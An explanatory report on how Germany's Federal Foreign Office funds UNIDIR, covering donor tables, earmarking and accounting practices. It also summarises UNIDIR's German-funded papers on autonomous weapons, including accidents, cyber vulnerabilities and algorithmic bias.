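# German Foreign Office funding of UNIDIR's research on military AI and autonomous weapons

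## How UNIDIR is paid for and why Germany funds it

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, researches disarmament and international security. It is part of the UN but autonomous, with its own director, board and budget. Nearly all of its money comes from voluntary contributions by governments and other donors, rather than from the dues that states owe to the UN's regular budget. Germany is one of the largest donors. Its foreign ministry, the Federal Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt), is responsible for the country's arms control policy, which for years has covered military artificial intelligence and lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). LAWS is the UN's working name for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have long disputed the exact definition.

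France proposed UNIDIR in 1978, at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, according to a United Nations account of its origins. It opened in 1980 inside the UN's training and research institute, and the Assembly made it autonomous in 1982. Its statute followed on 17 December 1984. The General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984) passed with 141 votes in favour, one against and three abstentions.

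### The statute and the research programme

The UN General Assembly gave UNIDIR four tasks in the statute: to supply fuller data on international security and the arms race, help all states take an informed part in disarmament efforts, assist negotiations already under way with "objective and factual studies and analyses", and do longer-term research that might prompt new negotiations. A Board of Trustees, made up of the Secretary-General's advisers on disarmament, adopts the yearly work programme and budget.

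Under Article IV, the Director and staff may not "seek or receive instructions from any Government". A donor therefore has no formal say over what a researcher concludes. Donors do affect which subjects get studied, because they choose what to pay for.

One of the subjects that has grown is technology. The Security and Technology Programme covers AI, cybersecurity and newer fields such as quantum computing. In 2025 it held UNIDIR's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, with more than 500 people in Geneva and another 6,000 online. It also ran regional consultations before the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of intergovernmental meetings outside the UN. These details come from UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), the latest of the annual reports to the General Assembly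 known as Director's Reports. Set beside the staffing table for 2022 in UNIDIR (2023), it gives this picture of the institute's posts:

| Area | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and technology | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| Conventional arms and ammunition | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4 | 10 |
| Space security | 1 | 4.5 |
| Gender and disarmament (2022), integrated approaches (2025) | 2 | 2.5 |
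| Managing exits from armed conflict | – | 7.5 |
| Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | 4 | 5 |
| Directorate and administration | 10 | 11.5 |
| Total | 41 | 77 |

The programme more than doubled in three years and overtook conventional arms as the largest. Its share of all posts rose less steeply, from 23 to 27 per cent, because the whole institute was growing. UNIDIR had 66 full-time personnel at the start of 2024 (UNIDIR, 2024). The 2025 total also includes vacant posts, including the Deputy Director's. The programme's 20.5 posts cover cybersecurity as well as AI, so they do not show how many people work on autonomous weapons.

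### The forums the research is meant for

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon and whose members meet in Geneva. The talks began in 2014. Since 2017 they have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite the name, consists of national delegations. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Its current mandate gave it until 2026 at the latest to agree on elements of an instrument, or on other possible measures.

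The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. It meets in New York, and every UN member has a vote. A majority can pass a resolution, but resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would. In recent years the committee has discussed military AI in general, including uses unrelated to firing weapons.

### Where the money comes from

UNIDIR took in $12.7 million in 2025 and spent $13.6 million, covering the gap with money carried over from earlier years. The UN regular budget supplied $786,442, about 6 per cent of the income. Most of this grant, called the subvention, paid for two senior posts. The Director's post cost $400,626, and that of the Executive Officer, who oversees finance and communications, cost $317,956. The grant also paid for quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups ($17,023) and three events in countries outside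 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries ($42,592). A few thousand dollars were left over.

Everyone else, including the head of the Security and Technology Programme, depends on other money. States could change this, because Article VII of the statute makes voluntary contributions the "principal source" of finance but allows the subvention to reach half of the voluntary income that donors have already paid or promised in writing. The subvention has never been near that limit in the years discussed here. The Assembly approved $577,800 for 2014 and 2015 together, and UNIDIR's Director warned at the time that core funding was "far from sufficient" and shrinking each year. An increase in December 2021 brought the subvention to $683,500 for 2022, enough for a second post.

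In late 2024 a UN assessment found that UNIDIR needed five more posts on the regular budget: the Deputy Director, three heads of programme and a head of communications. Since the UN's funding crisis of early 2025, UNIDIR has been arguing for exemption from a 20 per cent cut, which would reduce its 2026 subvention to $629,154. The institute drew up two budgets for 2026, a conservative one of $12.6 million and an "aspirational" one of $16.9 million. Its *Funding and support* page gives the higher figure as its needs for the year.

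### The path of a contribution

A project starts with the work programme. UNIDIR sets a research agenda for several years, its programmes turn this into workplans, and the Board of Trustees approves a programme of work for the following year. UNIDIR (2025), for example, recorded the Board's endorsement of the plans and budget for 2026. This approval has legal weight because the Director may accept a gift without the Board's consent only if it is unrestricted or the donor has designated it for an activity the Board has approved. Any other gift, such as one from a government for work outside the programme, needs the consent of the Board, which must take the Secretary-General's comments into account.

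UNIDIR's staff then prepare budgets for proposed work and look for donors. The institute also meets donors at forums twice a year and in bilateral talks. An interested government makes a pledge, which may cover a later year or several years. In 2022, for instance, Germany pledged $413,650 for 2023. UNIDIR left that sum out of its 2022 figures because it records a contribution under the year it is meant for. The government and UNIDIR also sign a funding agreement. In 2022, UNIDIR signed six agreements lasting two to four years, after an earlier batch had expired.

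The money goes into a special account, which the UN Controller administers under UN financial rules and the UN Board of Auditors can inspect. UNIDIR then applies a charge for programme support costs, the overheads of running projects, even if the donor is funding a single study on military AI. The rate is normally 7 per cent for money from the European Union and UN agencies and 13 per cent for other donors, including Germany, which comes to $65,000 on a contribution of $500,000. In 2025 the charge brought in $1,379,948, of which UNIDIR spent $987,311 on institutional personnel and $368,646 on services from the UN Office at Geneva.

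Most of the remaining money pays for people. UNIDIR reserves UN staff contracts mainly for heads and deputy heads of programme and for core institutional posts. It hires researchers as individual contractors through another UN body, the United Nations Office for Project Services. These contracts are cheaper and easier to add or cut as grants start and end. Donors can also pay for a person directly. In 2022 Germany funded a Junior Professional Officer, an early-career post, in the Director's office. The work covered the whole institute and included fundraising.

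UNIDIR prepares financial reports and gives its donors an update twice a year. It can carry unspent money into the next year if the agreement has a longer deadline or the donor grants an extension at no extra cost. The 2025 accounts show refunds of $299,830 to the United States and $3,193 to Liberia but list no reasons for them.

### Earmarking

Donors can earmark a contribution by specifying in the agreement how the money may be used. A tightly earmarked contribution pays for one project, such as a study of how human operators supervise an autonomous weapon. A softly earmarked one funds a whole programme, such as Security and Technology, and lets UNIDIR choose the projects. UNIDIR can use unearmarked money for any purpose, including core posts that no project would cover or the reserve it keeps for years when funding falls short.

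UNIDIR (2016) told the First Committee that its funders had an "overwhelming preference" for earmarked project money and could sometimes offer no other kind. Earmarking has loosened a little since then. By 2025 about half of donor revenue was softly earmarked, though only 7 per cent was free of any restriction. To comply with a new international public-sector accounting standard for revenue, UNIDIR had to set up multiple grants in 2025, which added to its administrative costs.

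In 2020 the UN General Assembly encouraged donors to give UNIDIR money without earmarks. Its *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024) instead encouraged states "to unearmark, or softly earmark" their contributions, with funding for a whole programme as the example. The change looks like a concession to what finance ministries will accept. The draft's title in the United Nations (2024) document listing shows that France and Germany tabled it, and General Assembly records show that it passed without a vote.

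### Germany's reasons

The 2024 resolution is probably the closest Germany has come to stating why UNIDIR in particular deserves money. The Assembly cited a need for "independent and in-depth research" on security and disarmament, and linked less restrictive funding to the institute's independence and impartiality. The whole Assembly agreed to this wording, but Germany was one of the two states that proposed the text.

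The Foreign Office's reasons for caring about the subject are easier to find because the government publishes a disarmament report every year. The German Federal Foreign Office's *2022 Annual Disarmament Report* (2023) lists controls on lethal autonomous weapons among the government's priorities. Its summary also presents strengthening NATO and pursuing arms control as complementary ways to increase security, an argument German ministers have needed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A year later, the Foreign Office wrote that the "breathtaking" progress of AI had shown most clearly how large the opportunities and risks of new technologies were, and called for international rules of conduct.

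The most recent account is the German Federal Government's *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* ("Arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation"), which the Foreign Office sent to parliament on 6 May 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). The government now puts deterrence and defence first and endorses arms control more coolly, "where these aims can still be realised". It still counts military AI among the most important challenges. It wants to use the technology where it helps, for instance in verifying agreements, to contain its risks, and to make sure that armed forces use it responsibly and only in line with international law. In the chapter on new technologies, the government reports that Germany supported UNIDIR's 2025 AI conference and took part in the institute's expert network on governing military AI. It also describes Germany as a bridge-builder between negotiating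 positions in the GGE.

Governments write such reports to present their policy in a good light, so they are good evidence of what Berlin says it wants but weaker evidence of why an official approves one grant and rejects another. Still, the inference is modest, because a country that wants rules most states would have to accept can use research that other delegations will read and not mistake for a German position paper.

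### Hamburg and Berlin

The Foreign Office also funds research on the same questions in Germany. The city of Hamburg provides basic funding for the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), an independent institute (Dahlmann 2023), and the Foreign Office has supported its *Arms Control and Emerging Technologies* project since 2019. The project covers weapons from nuclear to autonomous, and has a social science part, a natural science part and a "transfer" part that carries findings into politics. In February 2026, project researchers Ondřej Rosendorf and Anja Dahlmann published, with others, a study of public opinion on autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.

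According to IFSH's flyer *Research and Transfer Project Arms Control and Emerging Technologies*, the first grant ran for four years, to 2022, and the Foreign Office renewed it until 2026 after a panel judged the work favourably. The Foreign Office initiated the review, and IFSH contributed its *Review-Bericht Forschungs- und Transferprojekt Rüstungskontrolle und Neue Technologien* (2021). The flyer lists 302 publications, 69 events, 204 "interactions with policy- and decision-makers" and a Berlin office, opened in 2019, which was the institute's first outside Hamburg. It gives the project's goal as finding out how Germany could make cooperative approaches to arms control more effective. UNIDIR could not adopt that purpose because its statute obliges it to serve all states.

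The ministry also runs its own conference series, "Capturing Technology – Rethinking Arms Control". IFSH reported that one edition, a one-day event in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, brought together about 190 experts from diplomacy, science, think tanks and industry. Dahlmann, who heads IFSH's Berlin office, moderated the discussion on nuclear weapons and summed up the debate in the final panel. She argued that AI could help with military decisions and with verifying disarmament, but that it also speeds up warfare and can leave people less able to intervene when something goes wrong.

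## What Germany has given and what the accounts leave out

Germany gave UNIDIR $13.7 million for the six years from 2020 to 2025, about 26 per cent of all voluntary contributions. The European Union, the next largest donor, gave roughly half as much. These sums come from the donor tables in the Director's Reports. They cover everything UNIDIR does, from ammunition storage to outer space, and none of the tables gives an amount for military AI.

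| Year | Germany (US$) | All voluntary contributions (US$) | Germany's share | Counted in the year of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,324,592 | – | – | signature |
| 2017 | 1,151,000 | – | – | signature |
| 2018 | 1,137,656 | 6,921,487 | 16% | signature |
| 2019 | – | – | – | signature |
| 2020 | 1,285,013 | 6,310,689 | 20% | intended use |
| 2021 | 1,980,985 | 6,187,406 | 32% | intended use |
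| 2022 | 1,447,777 | 6,450,430 | 22% | intended use |
| 2023 | 3,603,276 | 10,531,639 | 34% | intended use |
| 2024 | 3,422,722 | 12,700,812 | 27% | intended use |
| 2025 | 1,966,585 | 11,067,086 | 18% | intended use |
| 2026, first quarter | 345,000 | 8,725,277 | 4% | intended use |

The percentages are Germany's amount divided by the total after refunds to donors. The total excludes the subvention and transfers from other UN bodies.

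Germany was UNIDIR's largest single donor in every year from 2020 to 2024. Its lead was narrowest in 2020, when Norway and the EU each gave just over $1 million. In 2023, Germany's contribution rose to two and a half times the previous year's, and this increase accounted for more than half of the growth in voluntary contributions.

In 2025 the EU moved ahead of Germany by only $59,702. According to its 2023 accounts, UNIDIR counted EU money as it delivered the agreed work. If it still did so in 2025, slightly slower work on an EU-funded project could have left Germany in first place.

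The entry for "Germany" does not specify a ministry, so treating the whole sum as Foreign Office money is an inference, though a reasonable one given the ministry's responsibility for arms control. UNIDIR lists German political foundations separately. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung gave $10,000 in 2025, and the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung gave $536 in 2024. Germany also helps fund UNIDIR indirectly through its UN dues and its payments into the EU budget, but the tables do not credit that money to Germany.

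### Two ways of counting a pledge

The last column of the table matters because UNIDIR has changed how it assigns contributions to years. Under the accounting standards the UN uses, a voluntary contribution becomes revenue when the agreement behind it becomes binding, usually when both sides have signed. A three-year pledge therefore appears in full in the first year and not at all in the next two. UNIDIR's donor tables used to follow this rule. Starting with the figures for 2020, UNIDIR has put each instalment in the year it is meant for, so that readers can compare the money available for a year with what the institute spent.

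The older German figures change when instalments are counted in the years they were for. Of the $1,324,592 listed for 2016, $849,257 was for 2017, which leaves $475,335 for 2016.

The 2018 table is the most misleading. UNIDIR listed Germany third that year, behind Norway with $3.2 million and the Netherlands with $1.2 million. Those two sums were pledges for 2019 to 2021, of which $1,053,741 and $400,000 were for 2019. Germany's $1,137,656 was all for 2019, so it was giving more for that year than either of them. Without the Norwegian and Dutch money for 2020 and 2021, Germany's share of the 2018 total rises from 16 per cent to about 28 per cent. Much of the apparent jump between 2018 and 2021 comes from how UNIDIR recorded multi-year pledges.

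The accounts for the years on either side of 2019 also fill part of the gap for that year. By the present method, Germany's contribution for 2019 was at least the $1,137,656 that UNIDIR had received in advance. In 2019, Germany also pledged $111,483 for 2020 and the same amount for 2021. UNIDIR included the 2021 instalment in its figure for that year.

Even the newer method does not show when UNIDIR spent the money. Because it had carried funds over, the institute began 2025 with $11.5 million in hand, close to a full year's spending. Some of Germany's large contributions for 2023 and 2024 may have paid for work done later.

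### First-quarter figures

Each Director's Report comes out in the summer and includes donor figures for the first three months of the current year. These are a poor guide to the full year, at least for Germany:

| Year | Germany by the end of March (US$) | Germany for the full year (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,629,472 | 3,422,722 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1,966,585 |
| 2026 | 345,000 | not yet known |

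The 2024 figure is close to the $1.6 million Germany pledged in 2023 for 2024. This suggests that first-quarter figures mostly consist of money donors have already promised, and that new agreements come later.

UNIDIR also has trouble predicting how much it will receive in the rest of a year. In April 2024 it expected another $1.3 million from all donors combined, mainly from France, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland. Germany alone then added nearly $1.8 million. For 2026, UNIDIR expects more than $4 million on top of the first-quarter total and names Germany among the likely sources. The $345,000 is therefore not evidence that Germany is withdrawing its funding.

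### Why the military AI share is missing

The donor tables have one line per donor and do not show which programmes the money went to. UNIDIR publishes the number of posts in each programme, but these figures do not show who pays for them. German funding has not risen and fallen with the number of posts in the Security and Technology Programme. In 2023, when Germany's contribution more than doubled, the programme grew by one post, from 9.5 to 10.5. It grew to 18.5 posts in 2024, when German funding fell slightly, and to 20.5 in 2025, when German funding fell by 43 per cent.

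Hiring can lag funding by a year or more, so this does not rule out a link. But several other parts of UNIDIR were growing alongside the technology programme. UNIDIR attributed its higher spending in 2023 partly to a project on how people leave armed groups, which had newly joined the institute, and to a second phase of work on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. It also mentioned growth in its work on conventional arms, chemical and biological weapons, and security and technology. The German increase could have paid for any of these.

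Even the total Germany gave to the technology programme would not show how much went to AI. The programme's job titles are generic ("Senior Researcher", "Project Coordinator") and do not separate AI from cybersecurity or quantum technology. Its publications give a rough idea of how the work supported by a donor to the whole programme can change from year to year. UNIDIR listed ten publications under security and technology for 2020. Five were about military AI or robot swarms, although two of these have nearly identical titles and may be the same study. For 2021 it listed 14, of which eight were about cyber operations or cybersecurity and only three about autonomous systems.

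Some AI work takes place elsewhere in the institute. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021) appears under the gender and disarmament programme. In 2025, researchers in the weapons of mass destruction programme studied how AI could affect biological and chemical threats, and those on the Middle East project studied its effect on the region. A full count of UNIDIR's spending on military AI would include this work and exclude most of the cyber work.

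### What the earmarking figures reveal

UNIDIR reports how tightly donors restrict their money, but only for all of them together:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly earmarked (one project) | 59% | 44% |
| Softly earmarked (a programme) | 36% | 49% |
| Unearmarked | 5% | 7% |

Despite the shift towards soft earmarking, the share of donor funds with no restrictions has fallen. It was 16 per cent in 2020, and UNIDIR put it at 8 per cent by 2022.

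These totals show that Germany tied most of its funding for UNIDIR to particular work in both 2024 and 2025, although it had sponsored a resolution asking donors to loosen their restrictions. In 2024, UNIDIR received $677,153 in unearmarked contributions from all its donors. Even if all of that came from Germany, the remaining $2.7 million of Germany's contribution, or 80 per cent, must have been restricted in some way. In 2025, when unearmarked contributions came to $909,856, the same subtraction leaves at least $1.06 million, or 54 per cent.

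That is compatible with the resolution, which accepted soft earmarking as an alternative. The totals cannot show whether Germany earmarked its money softly, because the tightly and softly earmarked totals were each large enough in both years to include its entire contribution. The totals also do not identify the programmes or projects that Germany chose.

### A calculation, not an estimate

The Security and Technology Programme had 20.5 of UNIDIR's 77 posts, or 26.6 per cent. If Germany's $1,966,585 for 2025 had been divided in proportion to staff numbers, the programme would have received about $520,000 for all its work, not only for AI.

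The figure gives only a sense of scale, because it changes with the posts counted and the year chosen. Excluding the 11.5 directorate and administration posts from the 77 gives about $615,000. Applying the original method to 2024 gives about $890,000, even though the programme had two fewer posts, because Germany's total was much higher that year.

More importantly, earmarked money is not allocated in proportion to staff numbers. Germany could have restricted its money to cybersecurity, ammunition management or a study of autonomous weapons. The published accounts are consistent with Germany having given the technology programme anything from nothing to nearly $2 million in 2025.

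### Where a finer breakdown might be

All the annual amounts above come from UNIDIR. Its agreements with Germany would show how the money was divided. German public records might also give a more detailed breakdown, most likely in the Foreign Office's section of the federal budget or the government's answers to questions from members of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

The government also sends the Bundestag regular reports on Germany's cooperation with the UN and annual reports on disarmament. For the missing year of 2019, these are *Zusammenarbeit zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und den Vereinten Nationen* (2020) and the *Jahresabrüstungsbericht 2019* (2020). The disarmament report on 2025 does at least mention German support for UNIDIR's AI conference.

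Aid statistics are a less promising source. Governments report official development assistance to the OECD, which decides what share of a contribution to an international body counts as aid. It set UNIDIR's share at 27 per cent in 2019. UNIDIR reported that some donors found this too low to justify using their development budgets. Canada applied for a higher share, and it rose to 36 per cent from 2024.

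UNIDIR also reported that the conventional arms programme and the project on leaving armed groups qualified in full as aid. It mentioned no such decision for the security and technology programme. An aid database could therefore include all of a German grant for ammunition management but only part or none of a grant for research on autonomous weapons. Totals from that database could understate Germany's interest in AI.

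### The fall in 2025

UNIDIR's total revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025. UNIDIR put this down to many states "taking a more cautious approach to funding". The donor table shows that the caution was very uneven. Here are the largest changes:

| Donor | 2024 (US$) | 2025 (US$) | Change (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,795,858 | 149,589 | −1,646,269 |
| Germany | 3,422,722 | 1,966,585 | −1,456,137 |
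| United Kingdom | 873,347 | 388,085 | −485,262 |
| Spain | 0 | 595,556 | +595,556 |
| European Union | 1,380,473 | 2,026,287 | +645,814 |
| Italy | 100,000 | 920,408 | +820,408 |

The American and German reductions together came to $3.1 million, nearly twice the net fall in voluntary contributions. Other donors, especially Italy, the EU and Spain, made up much of the difference.

The American case has a known cause, a US funding freeze in early 2025 that UNIDIR said immediately affected six staff positions. UNIDIR gave no comparable explanation for Germany, then or a year later, and mentioned no German budget cut. It did report that almost all its donors, especially those with multi-year agreements, had signalled more caution for 2025.

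Germany's contribution may have fallen because Berlin cut its funding or because a large agreement ended. Footnotes in earlier tables showed how much of Germany's money came from previous pledges, or how much it had promised for later years. The tables for 2024 and 2025 have no such footnotes, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. Germany's contributions for 2023 and 2024 were also exceptional. Its contribution for 2025 was 43 per cent lower than in 2024, but 36 per cent higher than in 2022 and almost the same as in 2021.

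Because funding was tighter, UNIDIR froze the creation of new posts, shortened contracts for vacant ones and allowed only essential travel. The technology programme gained two posts in 2025, but UNIDIR had already made and funded those appointments in late 2024, so they do not show that the programme was unaffected.

UNIDIR warns that past donor behaviour has become a weak guide to future income. In 2025 it projected voluntary contributions of $4.6 million for 2026. A year later it had raised that projection to $13.1 million, of which $8.7 million had been recorded by the end of March. It projects $9.2 million for 2027, which would leave a deficit of $4.2 million.

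## The research that carries Germany's name

The acknowledgements at the front of UNIDIR's publications give some of the funding details missing from the donor tables. The project most clearly linked to German money is "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies". The project, which grew out of work UNIDIR began in 2013, led to nine numbered papers between 2014 and 2018. Germany first funded it alongside other governments and later sponsored a whole phase.

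| No. | Year | Subject | Governments thanked for project money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | Framing the debate | Netherlands, Switzerland |
| 2 | 2014 | Meaningful human control | Netherlands, Switzerland |
| 3 | 2015 | Ethics and social values | unconfirmed |
| 4 | 2015 | Weapons at sea | Canada, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Switzerland |
| 5 | 2016 | Accidents | Canada, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands |
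| 6 | 2017 | Concerns and definitions | unconfirmed |
| 7 | 2017 | Cyber operations | Canada, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Switzerland |
| 8 | 2018 | Primer on AI | none by name |
| 9 | 2018 | Algorithmic bias | Germany |

UNIDIR credited only the Dutch and Swiss governments as funders in *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) and in the second paper, published the same year. Germany had become a funder by the time UNIDIR published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015). Germany's share of the funding for the three papers it funded with others is unknown.

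The link is strongest for the project's third phase. In an invitation to a side event in November 2017, UNIDIR credited support for Phase III to "the Federal Foreign Office of Germany", which identifies the part of the German government involved, at least for this phase. Paper no. 9, *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), built on a Phase III meeting in New York, and Germany is the only funder UNIDIR thanked in it. German money probably also paid for writing the paper, but the acknowledgement covers only the meeting and the phase.

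It is harder to tell whether papers no. 7 and no. 8 belong to the German-sponsored phase. Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR, who drafted no. 7, credited the five governments with "the activities leading to this paper", which included an expert meeting in November 2015. But she also discussed AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017, so she was still working on the text during the German-sponsored phase. In the AI primer, no. 8, the only funders UNIDIR thanked were its unnamed "core funders". It singled out the input of Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who had co-moderated the Phase III event a few months earlier. The primer may well belong to the German phase, but UNIDIR did not say so.

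### Control, ethics and definitions

UNIDIR published the first papers as the CCW talks were starting, mainly to clarify the terms of the debate. In no. 2, it examined the strengths and weaknesses of "meaningful human control", a phrase that some governments and campaigners wanted to make the test for every attack. CNAS, in a 2014 notice, called the paper an important contribution to the understanding of autonomy in weapons. In no. 3, on ethics and social values, UNIDIR argued that legal and technical discussion would not be enough to produce the prudence that sound policy needs.

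UNIDIR returned to terminology in no. 6, on concerns and definitions. Several definitions of autonomous weapons were already in circulation, and each addressed some concerns but not others. Choosing a definition was therefore partly a policy decision, which helps explain why states have struggled to agree on one.

The maritime paper is the earliest with confirmed German funding. Experts had suggested that fully autonomous weapons would probably appear first at sea, where there is less clutter for a machine to confuse with a target. *Popular Science*, in its report on the paper, explained that autonomy is also attractive underwater because radio and satellite signals travel poorly there. An autonomous submarine could work for days before surfacing to report and collect new orders, but this is also dangerous because nobody could supervise it in the meantime.

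Navies have since used uncrewed craft much more. In later research covering 2019 to 2024, UNIDIR identified 60 programmes in 17 countries and more than 40 attacks, with a marked rise since 2023. But people can steer uncrewed boats remotely, so these numbers support the paper's choice of subject more than its forecast about full autonomy.

### Why accidents would happen

Paper no. 5, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), covers how such weapons could cause harm that nobody intended. At the time, the CCW was mainly debating who is responsible when a machine attacks the wrong target. UNIDIR brought together 14 people in April 2016 to discuss unintended harm. It defined an accident as a failure that hurts people the operators did not mean to hurt, or hurts people at a time or place the operators did not intend.

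The argument starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so trouble in one part passes straight to the next. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

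UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, and thought machine learning would make matters worse. Even the people running a trained neural network did not fully understand its internal logic, and engineers had no formal way to prove how it would behave. They could test it in many situations, which is a much weaker guarantee. Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads by then, and the company still wanted much more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent testing programme for a weapon.

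Supporters of high reliability theory are more hopeful. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where strict training and constant attention to possible failures keep accidents rare. UNIDIR doubted that this approach would work for autonomous weapons, partly because it depends on people and the weapons would operate largely without them. Safety would also compete with other military aims. A commander might order radio silence to preserve surprise, even though it stopped the operator from monitoring a weapon and shutting it down. Commanders also wouldn't want weapons so predictable that the enemy could easily counter them.

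CCW delegates had talked about keeping a human "in the loop" to guard against machine error, or using machines to guard against human error. UNIDIR's most important warning for them was that an extra layer of protection also creates extra interactions, and so new ways to fail. Automation often changes the operator's job instead of removing it. Surprises become likely when a machine acts without immediate instructions, its operator has an incomplete idea of how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it will do next. People also tend to trust automated advice too readily. UNIDIR concluded that teams of humans and machines would not be enough, on their own, to prevent unintended harm.

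All of this is based on cases from nuclear plants, space shuttles, aircraft and financial markets, because few if any weapons in 2016 fitted the description. Those cases are good evidence of how accidents arise, but much weaker evidence of how often autonomous weapons would have them. A military could accept that accidents are inevitable and still judge the rate tolerable.

### Autonomous weapons and cyber operations

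In no. 7, Vignard described a gap between two sets of UN talks. The CCW discussed physical weapons, in meetings that campaigners and outside experts could attend. A separate series of expert groups, set up at the First Committee's request, discussed cyber operations, with only 15 to 25 member states and no observers. Foreign ministries usually sent people from different departments to each. As a result, she argued, diplomats discussed each technology as if it were developing in isolation, although software would make conventional weapons more autonomous.

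The paper is a synthesis of expert opinion. Thirteen named people took part in the 2015 meeting, including the philosopher Patrick Lin, who moderated and synthesized the discussion. UNIDIR also consulted experts who asked to remain anonymous.

Vignard first set out what the two fields have in common. Private companies lead both, so governments do not control most of the research or the infrastructure. Traditional arms control also works poorly for both. Export officials can list missile parts, but anyone can copy a program in seconds and send it anywhere. A "zero-day exploit", an attack that uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers, cannot go on a control list in advance, and it is worthless once everybody knows about it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, had tried to restrict intrusion software but hampered legitimate security research. Inspection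 also looked difficult because states and companies were unlikely to open their code, and inspectors might not be able to tell whether it was military.

She then described three ways the fields could affect each other. The simplest is an arms race. Autonomous weapons give an opponent a reason to develop cyber operations against them, which leads to better-protected weapons and then more sophisticated attacks.

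A second danger comes from systems that each work as designed but react to each other. Two online booksellers once used automatic pricing programs that pushed the price of a biology textbook, normally under $40, to more than $23 million before someone noticed. Vignard feared a military version, a "flash conflict" in which systems escalate before people can intervene, and pointed out that an attacker could deliberately trigger one. It could even happen within one army, because its weapons come from different suppliers. Using the same code in all of them would make them easier to integrate, but every weapon would then share any flaw.

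The third is hacking. After a review in 2014, the Pentagon's head of weapons testing found significant cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the US systems tested. Vignard saw no reason why autonomous weapons would be immune, and several reasons why they could be worse:

- Operators who have lost contact with a weapon cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it, and a long deployment gives an enemy more time to find a flaw. The "Heartbleed" bug existed in many of the world's computers for almost two and a half years before anyone discovered it.
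- An enemy can alter what a machine perceives. Small changes to a stop sign, for instance, can make a self-driving car's neural network classify it as a different sign. A weapon could misclassify a target in the same way.
- Learning systems sometimes make surprising but good choices, as AlphaGo did in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Operators who get used to this lose one of their signs that something is wrong.

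She opposed merging the two sets of talks because cyber operations raise questions about "territory" and "armed attack" in the UN Charter that physical weapons do not. But she recommended that CCW states decide whether their definition covered cyber operations, and remember that what they agreed about human control could affect such operations even if the definition excluded them. The Red Cross's working definition, any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, did not rule them out. A US directive of 2012 excluded autonomous cyber systems, but people familiar with its drafting told UNIDIR that this was a practical decision to avoid delay, not a judgement that cyber and physical weapons were different in principle.

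The hacking argument is the best supported because it starts from tests of real weapons. The flash conflict argument is an analogy with shops and stock markets, and Vignard cited no military case.

### Bias in machines that select targets

The New York meeting that informed no. 9, a primer, took place on 5 October 2017. UNIDIR developed the primer with input from David Danks and Emily LaRosa, among others. Little had been written about bias in weapons, so UNIDIR drew on civilian cases and examined what they would mean for a machine that chooses targets.

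UNIDIR used "bias" neutrally, to mean a deviation from some standard, so the same algorithm can be unbiased by one standard and biased by another. Suppose a bank trains a program to predict which borrowers will default. If race is correlated with default in the old data, the most accurate program will use race, which many countries forbid. Removing race from the data may not help, because a person's address can reveal much the same thing. The bank must choose between a statistical bias and a moral or legal one. The problem also reinforces itself, because a bank that refuses loans to a group never learns how many of its members would have repaid.

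The primer gives five sources of bias:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data do not match the place of use | A weapon's sensors perform worse on a different kind of soil |
| Focus | The program uses information it should not | A lender's program uses legally protected information |
| Processing | The program's own assumptions distort the result | A weapon trained on few samples assumes the wrong frequency for what it will meet |
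| Transfer | People use the system outside its intended setting | A weapon that works on open ground goes into a crowded city |
| Interpretation | People misread the output | A commander misunderstands how a weapon classifies ships |

The ship example shows why fixing the program is not always enough. The weapon fires at any ship that crosses a line, but the commander believes it distinguishes friends from enemies. It then attacks friendly ships inside the line and ignores hostile ones just outside, even though it is working as its designers intended. Courts and parole boards made a similar mistake with programs they used to judge whether prisoners would reoffend. The programs predicted arrests, which partly reflect where police choose to look, but users read the scores as predictions of crime.

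Some bias is useful, and engineers may deliberately add one kind to offset another. UNIDIR did not propose removing all bias, which it thought would arguably require a random number generator. Control was the harder issue for the CCW, because most ideas of human control assume that people can either predict what a weapon will do or intervene in time, and with so many possible sources of bias, they could not always predict this accurately.

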